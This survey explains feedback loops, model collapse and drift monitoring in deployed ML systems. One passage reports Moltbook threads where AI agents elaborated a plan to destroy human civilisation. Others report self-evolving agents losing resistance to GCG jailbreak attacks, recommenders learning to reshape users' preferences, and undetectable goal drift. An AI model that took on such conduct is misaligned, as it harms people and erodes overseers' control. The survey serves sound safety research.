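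Retraining misses this because it fits the average outcome without accounting for how the forecast affects the spread. Kabra and Patel derive a penalty with which retraining reaches the lowest error, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly the model affects the average and the spread. Whether the stable forecast is worse depends on its purpose. It is right on average, whereas the forecast of 0 is too low by 1 and has a lower error only because, as with the coin, it steers the outcomes, in this case by making them less variable.

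They also show that if each retraining uses only N new examples, sampling error keeps moving the model around the stable point, however many rounds there are. When the average outcome shifts by μ for each unit of change in the model, the variance of this movement is 1/(1 − μ²) times what it would be without feedback, or about five times as large for μ = 0.9. The movement does not become a runaway loop, and a larger N makes it smaller.

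The operator can remove the movement completely by using more examples each round or by applying a steadily growing penalty on changes to the model. The growing penalty needs fewer examples, but it makes each update smaller than the last, so the model falls further and further behind if the world is also drifting. Kabra and Patel's proof assumes that the world is not drifting.

### A tutor that underestimates its students

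A feedback loop can also start from a measurement error. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated tutor that estimates a student's ability from graded answers and sets questions at that level. The grader sometimes rejects a correct answer because the student writes non-standard English. The tutor then underestimates the student and sets easier questions, from which the student learns less. Success on the easy questions seems to confirm the low estimate.

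A simplified version of their model has an exact threshold for how many correct answers the grader can reject before the student stops learning. Ability and difficulty run from 0 to 1, and students learn only from questions whose difficulty is within 0.12 of their ability. The tutor aims for a recorded success rate of 50%. At the easy edge of the useful range, a student answers 52.1% of questions correctly. If the grader rejects 4% of correct answers, the recorded rate at that edge falls to the 50% target. With a higher rejection rate, the tutor settles on questions that are too easy to teach anything, and the student's ability declines through forgetting.

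The threshold is so low because difficulty has little effect on success in this model. Even the most able student answers the easiest question correctly only 67% of the time. Kamalov and colleagues also simulate a steeper relation between difficulty and success, for which the same calculation gives a threshold of about 11%.

The full simulation follows 10,000 artificial students for 100 questions each. All start with an average ability of 0.5, and the grading error affects a fifth of them. The table shows how far the affected students fall behind the others.

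| Correct answers rejected | Gap, simple tutor | Gap, neural-network tutor | Gap, simple tutor with ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

The neural-network tutor estimates ability more accurately and tolerates more grading error before learning suffers, but it still underestimates the affected students. The trap is milder than in the simplified model. Even when the grader rejected 30% of correct answers, the simple tutor's affected students finished at an average of 0.616, so they progressed slowly but did not decline.

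The ability test interrupts the loop. If a student's estimated ability stays well below their peers' for five questions in a row, the tutor sets a question slightly harder than its estimate suggests. If the student answers correctly, the tutor raises its estimate to that level. Random exploration, in which the tutor occasionally sets a question of arbitrary difficulty, barely helped. At a 5% rejection rate, it reduced the gap only from 0.038 to 0.035.

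The same faulty grader marks these tests, but a pass is still reliable because the simulated grader never accepts a wrong answer. Real graders do accept wrong answers, and one of the three small language models that Kamalov and colleagues tried as graders accepted at least a quarter of them. With such a grader, the tests could push estimates too high. The tests also raised the final ability of unaffected students from 0.922 to 0.975, so part of the tests' benefit comes from correcting a tutor that lagged behind all students.

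About half the tests end in failure, which could discourage real students. In the harshest variant, each failure stopped a student from learning for five questions and lowered the tutor's estimate. At a 5% rejection rate, the affected students reached a final ability of 0.947 instead of 0.972, still well above the 0.884 they reached without tests.

The evidence for the grading error is thin. Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers in standard English, then rewrote them with typical second-language features. Of the three models tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected two of the second-language versions and the others rejected none. No students took part, and nobody has shown that this loop operates in a working tutoring system.

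### Learners that gain by changing their users

The tutor changes its students by accident, but a training procedure can also reward a system for changing its users, even if nobody intends this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a news recommender can improve its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. Ordinary training usually keeps the system from learning the second option, because each update depends only on the current error.

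Krueger and colleagues test a learner that has to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. The intended answer is zero for both, and ordinary gradient descent finds it. They then add population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happen to make their own later rounds easier get better scores, so selection spreads their behaviour. Large populations often failed the test, even though the measure of performance did not change.

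A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Weaker ones caused less change with selection than without it. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows how selection alters that influence but not how strong the influence is in reality. A company that tries several recommenders on live users and keeps the one with the most clicks applies similar selection.

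Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This reduced failures in the artificial tests to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, but it did not work in the news simulation.

### What design can remove

Design can stop a feedback loop from running away, but the data still differ from what they would be without the model. In the video example with p = 1, the predictions stop moving, yet people watch for 4f* instead of the f* they would watch if predictions had no influence. To reduce that difference, the platform has to lower b itself, for instance by giving predictions less weight in placement, which loses some of their benefit. Removing an incentive has a similar limit. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's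 preferences may still change them incidentally.

A strong damping penalty also slows the response to changes the system did not cause, so the right amount of damping depends on how much of the drift is self-caused. An operator could estimate this share with an experiment like Netflix's, in which comparable groups of users get different models at the same time. The experiment works only if the groups do not influence each other, which is doubtful for road traffic or a housing market.

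None of these studies tests its remedy on a working system. Perdomo and colleagues come closest with a simulation that uses real credit records, but they invent the rule for how borrowers react. Their theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when the company deploys it. But people who have used a recommender for years may well react differently from new users, and if they do, going back to an earlier model would not bring back the earlier data.

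## What happens when a system learns only from its own outputs

In a feedback loop between a recommender and its viewers, the data always reflect something the model did not produce, such as the quality of a video. A generative model, which produces text, images or other data, can train entirely on its own outputs, with each version learning from what the previous one generated. This often leads to a loss of accuracy and variety that researchers call model collapse, a form of system drift.

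### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose the model is a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian, which has only a mean and a variance. Each generation draws n samples from the current distribution and fits a new one to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too low on average. After k generations the expected variance is

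(1 − 1/n)ᵏ · σ₀²

where σ₀² is the variance at the start. With n = 100, about 37% of it remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. But the variance in each run still shrinks to zero, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). Random errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations without the bias, and about 13% with it. Without the bias, the average across runs stays constant only because a few runs end up with very large variances.

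The time to collapse is roughly proportional to n, the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes about a million generations to fall to 37% of its initial value.

Suresh and colleagues also study a model that only counts how often each word occurs. A word missing from one generation's sample gets a probability of zero and can never return, so rare words tend to disappear long before common ones. By their formula for large samples, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with about 82% for a word that appears ten times and almost 100% for one that appears 100 times.

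Hardt's analysis of language-model loops shows that a model trained only on its own text does not change if it has unlimited samples and fits them perfectly. Collapse therefore comes from errors in copying rather than from the loop itself. Without those errors, however, the model would also keep every mistake it started with.

### The 2024 demonstration

The best-known experiment on model collapse is reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which rare cases disappear, from late collapse, in which the model bears little resemblance to the original data. Besides sampling error, it names two causes: a model too simple to represent the data, and a training procedure that does not find the best fit. A larger sample does not remove either.

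Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The tuned model then generated a dataset of the same size by continuing 64-token passages of the original text (a token is a word or part of one), and the next generation of the model was trained on that dataset. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, fell from 115 to 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original data, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of that data.

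Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably added to the loss. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unusual wording before any refitting. But the original passages still served as prompts, so the loop was not completely closed.

### Replacing data or accumulating them

In these set-ups, each generation's data replace most or all of the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if generated data instead accumulate alongside the original data. It analyses a sequence of linear regression models, each fitted to labels that earlier models produced, with fresh noise added each time.

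If every generation uses only the newest labels, the noise from each round adds fully to the noise already there, and after n generations the error is n times the first model's error. In a growing pool, the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive. Their noise moves the fit by a factor of 1/i, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

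times the first model's error, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a dataset that grows at the same rate but consists only of the latest model's outputs. Each round then adds 1/i instead of 1/i², and the error grows without limit, though slowly.

| Generations | Newest data only, fixed size | Newest data only, growing size | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
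| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Faster growth would change the middle column. If the dataset doubled in size with each generation, the errors would add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2. Even a loop that discards all its original data can therefore keep its error bounded, but its twentieth generation would need more than 500,000 times as much data as its first.

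The experiments broadly agree with this theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting each generation from a newly initialised model. Test error rose when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated. To check that the larger dataset was not the whole explanation, the researchers also trained models on purely generated datasets of the same growing size. These models still got worse, though more slowly. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment measures distance from a starting dataset, not from human writing.)

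Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. The model's error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the images stopped showing details such as glasses. A run of a few generations is too short to show whether such an error would eventually level off.

### Limits on the accumulation result

Besides keeping the original data, the bound requires conditions on the model and enough original samples. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation on a pool that starts with n real samples and grows only by adding model outputs. If the probabilities depend smoothly on the model's parameters, and some other standard conditions hold, the distance between the fitted and true parameters stays of order 1/√n even as the real share of the pool goes to zero. This requires n to be at least of the order of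 a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

Without smoothness, collapse can follow the first batch of generated data. In one construction by Barzilai and Shamir, the real data lie evenly between 0 and 1, but the family of models can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, including a spike that becomes extremely narrow as that probability grows. The first fit is almost perfect, but there is a fixed probability that one of the n samples it generates falls between 2 and 3. If one does, the next fit puts the spike on that sample, because a spike that narrow gives it a very high likelihood. This moves a substantial share of the distribution there, even though half the training data are still real. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and expect ordinary neural networks to satisfy most of their conditions approximately, so it mainly shows that keeping the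 original data does not by itself guarantee that collapse is avoided.

A bounded error can still be higher than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on an accumulated pool can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, which researchers dispute. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. By that standard, an accumulating loop can collapse while its error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position* (2025) argues that error will probably not grow without limit even if human data become a vanishing share of the internet.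 These claims are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

Recent work gives no single figure for how much real data is enough. In an illustration from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution stays stable when 90% of each round's training data is fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that more human data is required than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines another possible point of failure, a step that selects input variables before the final training. If the labels come from earlier models, this step might discard variables that matter.

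Keeping old data also slows correction. Suppose 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model. In Hardt's analysis, every round then multiplies the model's error by 0.9, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. If the company instead keeps all earlier data in one pool, and 10% of each round's additions are fresh, the error after t rounds shrinks only in proportion to t^(−0.1). A tenfold reduction then takes more than ten billion rounds if the first pool is the size of one round's additions. Hardt again assumes unlimited samples, so the calculation leaves out the sampling noise that a large pool reduces. An engineer has to weigh that protection against how long the pool preserves old mistakes.

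### The self-evolution trilemma

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues extended this reasoning from accuracy to safety. They argue that a society of AI agents that learn from their own interactions cannot have continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input and unchanged safety all at once.

The argument starts from an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible output z the probability it should have under human standards of safety. Wang and colleagues measure the system's departure from this standard by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

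D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) · log( π*(z) / Pₜ(z) )

where Pₜ is the distribution of the outputs on which the agents train in round t, and the sum covers all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. It becomes large if the agents rarely produce outputs to which the standard gives a high probability.

Isolation means that the agents' next state depends only on their present state and on chance. Whatever they know about π* has to come from the models they started with. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then applies. If Θₜ is the joint state of all the agents and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

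I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

so no round can add information about the safety standard.

Sampling error can leave a rare safe behaviour out of a round. If the agents produce N outputs and each has probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance that none do is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 1,000 outputs, that is 37%. Such a behaviour might be refusing a dangerous request that rarely comes up when agents talk to each other.

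Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour's expected probability falls by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder, if neither it nor anything similar appears in the training data. Over repeated rounds, the lost probability goes either to unsafe outputs or to a narrower range of safe ones, and they argue that the divergence grows in both cases.

### Gaps in the proof

The data processing inequality rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. An isolated system can keep everything its original model contained about π* by storing a frozen copy of that model. Retaining the original training data in the pool likewise preserves whatever information those data contain. The formal model in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* excludes both options because every agent retrains in every round on only the newest outputs. This is the replacement setting, for which existing theory already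 predicted collapse at a fixed sample size.

A frozen copy of the original model does not prove that all three properties can hold together. The system would have to use the copy, for instance by comparing its new behaviour with the old, and the copy may be a poor guide to abilities the original never had. A system can also carry information about safety without behaving safely. An agent that reliably did the opposite of what the standard required would carry as much information about the standard as a perfectly safe one. Showing that lost information makes a system more dangerous therefore requires a separate argument, which the assumption of decay supplies.

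That assumption is plausible in simple cases, but it already contains part of the conclusion. In the word-counting model, a word with an expected count of one has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next sample. When it does appear, it appears about 1.6 times on average, so its average frequency over many runs stays the same, even though most runs eventually lose the word by chance. Neural networks are harder to predict because training on one behaviour can strengthen or weaken others that look quite different.

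The main theorem also assumes that a gap already exists between the system and the standard, π*. It concerns a safe behaviour that has at least some fixed probability under π*, but that the agents produce, counting anything similar, at most about c times in N outputs, for some constant c. This gap is wide for large N, and the theorem does not prove that every isolated system reaches it. The corollary states that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward" degradation, which is a weaker claim than the impossibility in the paper's abstract.

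### Moltbook and the 20-round experiment

Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a closed community and describe threads from it. In one, agents announced that they had joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism. In another, some agents added detail to a plan for destroying human civilisation, calling it academic or hypothetical.

Moltbook was probably not isolated from people. One of the paper's cases begins when an account that Wang and colleagues describe as a user posts a call for AIs to go on strike. The theorem also concerns models that retrain on their outputs, while the threads are conversations and could show the effect of context on models whose weights haven't changed. Wang and colleagues do not report how common such threads were, so the cases illustrate possible failures but do not measure a trend.

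Their experiment is closer to the theory. They built two self-evolving systems from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion parameters, and ran each for 20 rounds. One used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn higher rewards. In this system, a questioner agent set problems, a solver agent learned from them, and the solver's results then helped update the questioner. In the other, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory.

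After each round the researchers attacked the agents with GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that a model will comply. They used 50 harmful requests and rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Under reinforcement learning the average harm rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the attack succeeded more often. Accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its TruthfulQA accuracy fell more steeply.

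The requests and questions were the same throughout, so later rounds can be compared with earlier ones, and the two ways of learning with each other. But Wang and colleagues do not report testing an unchanged copy of the model, agents that received the same number of updates from ordinary harmless data, or a version of the loop with outside correction. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of isolation from that of updating a model many times. *SEABench* (2026), which does compare evolving agents with non-evolving ones, found more safety failures in those that evolved. That makes a real decline more likely but does not identify isolation as its cause.

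### Testing and preserving safety

In a weaker version of their claim, Wang and colleagues propose only that nobody can assume a closed self-evolving system will stay safe. In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues ask the practical question of whether safety properties survive as agents accumulate experience and reuse it in new contexts. They argue that one-time measurements cannot answer this, so researchers should keep testing agents as they adapt. They also note that experience from harmless tasks can reduce safety, so removing harmful training material may not be enough. To test the effect of isolation itself, researchers would also have to run otherwise identical loops with and without outside information. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026), it is still an open question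 whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

Chen and colleagues also describe a possible cause of drift that does not depend on sampling error. Self-evolving agents tend to keep updates that help them complete tasks. If the test for keeping an update omits a safety requirement, updates that weaken safety can pass, and their effects can add up. Larger samples would slow the loss of rare behaviours in a refitted model, but they would not correct the omission in the test.

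Among the remedies that Wang and colleagues propose, only human review of the agents' data and a regular supply of real-world data end the isolation. A higher sampling temperature makes outputs more random, which adds variety but no information about the safety standard. Deleting old memories can remove harmful content, but it adds no such information either. Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing the agents with their original base model every few rounds and restoring a safe checkpoint if they have moved too far. This check can run without human input, so even an isolated system can use the frozen copy.

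Comparing the agents with the original base model can limit how far they move from it, if the comparison detects the relevant changes. Tightening the limit reduces drift but also discards useful learning. Because the comparison measures difference from the original rather than harm, it may reject a safe new skill and accept a flaw that the original already had. When the agents face a decision that the base model handled badly or never encountered, people outside the system have to supply the judgement.

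## How soon slow change can be detected, and when to act on it

Comparing a system with its original version limits drift only if the comparison reveals the change early enough to act on it. Random variation hides small changes, so a detector needs many observations to tell drift from noise. Lowering its alarm threshold shortens the wait but produces more false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the study of this trade-off to Shewhart and Page's work on industrial quality control.

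### Adding up small deviations

Page's 1954 cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. For each new observation x, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability after the suspected change to its probability before the change. The test resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the monitored quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the engineer wants to detect a jump in the average to 1. Each observation x then adds x − 0.5 to the score, which is reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Before the jump, these additions average −0.5, so the score stays near zero. After the jump, they average +0.5 and the score rises. The reset prevents a long stable period from building up a deficit that would delay the alarm.

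Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that a threshold of ln(1/α) keeps the average time to a false alarm at 1/α observations or more. For one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the threshold is 9.21. A jump of size m adds m²/2 per observation to the detector's statistic, so the detector takes about 18 observations to find a jump of size 1 and about 1,840 to find a jump of size 0.1. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example of a 0.1 jump that is invisible on a plot of the data but sets off an alarm after 60 observations. A delay that short requires a much lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

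### How long a slow ramp stays hidden

Suppose the average rises by s with every observation instead of jumping. By observation i it has risen by s·i, so that observation adds (s·i)²/2 to the expected evidence. Over n observations, the expected evidence totals about s²n³/6.

Liang and colleagues prove that when false alarms are rare, no detector can have a worst-case delay much shorter than the time this sum takes to reach ln(1/α). Their own example is the exponential growth of infections in a pandemic, but a ramp meets the same conditions. Solving for n gives

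n ≈ (6 · ln(1/α) / s²)^(1/3)

The table uses one false alarm per 10,000 observations. The last column adds up how far the average was from zero at each observation before the alarm.

| Slope, s | Observations until alarm | Average at alarm | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.82 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 380 | 0.38 | 73 |
| 0.0001 | 1,770 | 0.18 | 156 |
| 0.00001 | 8,210 | 0.08 | 337 |

A slower drift is smaller when the detector finds it, but more total deviation has built up by then. If the monitored quantity is the loss on each prediction, the last column gives the total extra loss users have suffered by the time of detection.

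Accepting ten times as many false alarms would shorten the wait for detection by only 9%. More data helps more. If the drift per day stays the same, eight times as many observations a day halve the number of days needed to detect it.

These first-order figures assume independent observations and a detector built for a known slope. A threshold of 9.21 may also give fewer false alarms than the target allows, in which case a lower threshold would be enough and would shorten the delay. Liang and colleagues show that a detector that searches over a range of possible slopes has the same first-order delay. Either detector has to look back over at least as many observations as the delay, which is 1,770 in the third row.

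Detectors built for sudden jumps do worse on ramps. If a CUSUM test is set for a jump of 0.5, its score starts to rise on average only when the mean of the data passes 0.25. At a slope of 0.0001 per observation, that takes 2,500 observations, by which time the ramp detector has usually raised its alarm. In a simulated example from *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), standard change-point models detected the start of a gradual change much later than a model designed for gradual change, and signalled its end too early.

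### Error rates and adaptive windows

If labels arrive soon after each prediction, an engineer can monitor the model's errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over all t predictions since the last reset, together with its standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores both values from when their sum was lowest. DDM gives a warning when the current sum exceeds the stored error rate by two stored standard deviations, and an alarm at three. After an alarm, DDM replaces the model with one trained on the examples collected since the warning.

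Suppose a model has a 10% error rate over its first 10,000 predictions, and the rate then rises steadily by one percentage point per 10,000 predictions. If we ignore random fluctuation, DDM raises the alarm after about 20,000 more predictions. By then the current error rate is 12%, but the average over all 30,000 predictions is only 10.7% because the early predictions count as much as the recent ones.

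ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà that avoids some of this dilution. It keeps a window of recent values, such as errors coded as 0 or 1, and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) )

it drops the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the parts, n is their total and δ sets the false-alarm rate. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, much as in Mazzetto and Upfal's doubling method, though ADWIN compares a single average instead of every candidate classifier. When ADWIN drops old data, it also loses the evidence of how far the stream had already moved.

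### Why the reference has to stay fixed

Many monitoring reports compare each week with the week before. Suppose a system receives 500 observations a week, with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises by 0.0001 per observation. Successive weekly averages then differ by 0.05 on average, which is less than the standard error of that difference, √(2/500) ≈ 0.063.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about one in eight of these comparisons. It would raise about five alarms over 40 weeks, compared with two expected from chance alone, and each would show only a small change. Yet the average has moved by 2 over those 20,000 observations, twice the standard deviation of a single observation.

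If the engineer keeps the first week's data as a fixed reference, the drift is clear four weeks later, when the average differs from the reference by 0.20, more than three standard errors. Keeping every weekly average would also reveal the drift here, since the weekly differences add up to the difference between the last week and the first. Keeping the data themselves is safer because the next drift may affect something other than the average.

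For images or text, engineers can compare whole distributions with a two-sample test such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and a function called a kernel scores how similar two lists are. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = (average similarity within the recent sample) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

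The statistic's expected value is zero if both samples come from the same distribution. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) compares the latest 256 inputs with a fixed set of 2,048 from the start of deployment. It processes both sets with the current model, so updating the model changes how drift is measured even though the reference inputs stay the same. Using a saved copy of the original model for monitoring would avoid this.

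A fixed reference has a practical drawback, which is that it keeps signalling changes the operator already knows about and accepts, such as an older audience. The operator can replace it, but frequent replacement brings back the weakness of the weekly comparison. (Companies face the same choice when they compare an update either with the original version or only with the latest one.)

### What input tests miss and what they exaggerate

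Concept drift that leaves the input distribution unchanged cannot be detected without fresh labels. For example, if a recession makes the same kinds of loan applicants more likely to default, a test that uses only the inputs and the model's scores cannot detect the change, however many applications it covers.

Lamaakal and colleagues simulate such a case by leaving the images unchanged and gradually swapping their correct labels. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the only signal they monitor that can respond to this change, and measuring it requires labels.

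Input tests also flag many changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones, including some with motion blur or zigzag lines. Only shifting the digits' position, arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, consistently raised the error by more than their tolerance. In a second test, they added artificial fog of three densities to photographs, and only the densest was consistently harmful. A good two-sample test would probably have flagged all of these changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless shifts should not trigger expensive interventions, which is a reason to monitor errors where labels exist.

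### Checking continuously

An ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the engineer runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who repeats such a test indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model is stable. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 stable streams and rechecked an ordinary confidence bound as the data arrived. The share of streams with a false alarm soon passed the nominal 10%, but it stayed below 10% when they used a bound designed to hold at all times at once.

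Before release, their monitor calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from a labelled sample. As new labels arrive, it recalculates a lower bound on the error rate in use, and it raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true increase in the error rate stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, for example 5%. The monitor works even if the data keep drifting, provided the observations are independent.

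A more cautious test requires a larger rise in error before it raises an alarm. In one experiment, the initial sample had 1,000 examples, which put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm could sound only when the lower bound was about 7.5 points above that rate.

Under drift, the monitor tracks the running risk, which is the average error since release. In a simulation where one class grew from 25% to 85% of cases, the monitor consistently detected the harm. But the running risk lags behind slow drift. If the error rises steadily from the day of release, the average rises only half as far as the current error. The current error can therefore rise by ten points before the average exceeds a tolerance of five, even with unlimited labels. A long stable period before the drift makes the lag worse.

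Starting a new test at every time step removes this dilution, but it guarantees only that a false alarm will take at least 1/δ observations on average. Small harms still take the longest to detect. In a related scheme from *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay grows as the increase in error gets smaller.

Later work mostly tries to reduce the need for labels or to narrow what monitors detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) again tests the average error so far. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes other monitors that use few true labels, or that use none and rely on a second model to estimate the errors. That second model is trained on past data, so concept drift can make it wrong too.

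Farran's monitor checks whether outcomes remain consistent with the predicted probabilities and estimates when a change began. On a standard artificial benchmark, it took much longer to detect drift that affected only part of the input range. For credit models, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether differences in predicted risk still match differences in default, and ignores changes in the overall default rate. That suits a lender who only ranks applicants, but one who sets interest rates would also need to monitor the overall default rate.

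Some of these false-alarm guarantees assume that a monitor's scores are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. Adaptive systems may break this assumption. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives. When a forecasting model adapts, its scores can come to depend on earlier ones, and the stated false-alarm rate may no longer hold.

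### What a system's own record cannot settle

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a general argument that reliably detecting goal drift requires information from outside the agent's internal record. Goal drift occurs when an AI agent no longer pursues the goal that the responsible person or institution authorised. Suppose a monitor reads the agent's complete internal record, which contains every input, intermediate state, output and log available to the agent. If two possible runs leave identical records but the agent has drifted in only one, the monitor must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

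In one example, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to service B and every response looks the same, the agent updates the wrong service, but the record is identical to one of a correct update. Proof of identity from the service itself would show which service the agent had reached.

The short proof rules out a monitor that is right about every run, but not one that is right about most runs. It applies only if such a pair of runs can occur, which the operator has to establish for each deployment. Concept drift without labels fits the argument well, because the inputs and outputs can be the same while the correct answers differ. Li and colleagues accept that statistical monitoring can be useful, especially with reference labels. The outside information need not come from a person each time. Li and colleagues base their case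 for human judgment on who may set and revise the goal.

A second theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops), which is known to be impossible. Engineers can still prove results about restricted kinds of system, or check a system over a finite period.

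Li and colleagues conclude that checks have to continue during operation, and they propose a rule for spacing them. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are correct with probability at least p^L. Keeping this above a target τ requires

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

If each step is 95% reliable, the agent can take 13 steps between checks and still have at least a 50% chance of making no errors. If each step is 99% reliable, it can take 68. If the required chance is 90% instead, an agent with 95% reliability per step can take only two.

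The 50% target is lenient, since it lets nearly half of all 13-step segments contain an error before the check. The checks can also fail. For a 100-step task with eight checks, each with a 99% chance of correcting an existing error, Li and colleagues put the chance that any check leaves an error at 3.8% at most. With a single check at the end, the chance is at most 1.0%, but that check comes too late for irreversible mistakes. The rule does not account for the resources used by checking, and Li and colleagues leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile.

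Slow drift can also lower p itself. If p drops from 95% to 93%, the chance of 13 correct steps falls from 51% to 39%, and the spacing should shrink to nine steps. The rule does not detect this decline, so the operator has to keep measuring p against an outside standard.

### From an alarm to a response

Lamaakal and colleagues built a controller that chooses how to respond to a drift alarm. It uses monitoring signals to estimate the probabilities of covariate shift, concept drift, drift in one subgroup and no drift. It also requests labels for randomly chosen recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the recent error rate. If that bound is at most 20%, the controller can do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, adapt the model or request more labels. Above 20%, it passes cases to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version.

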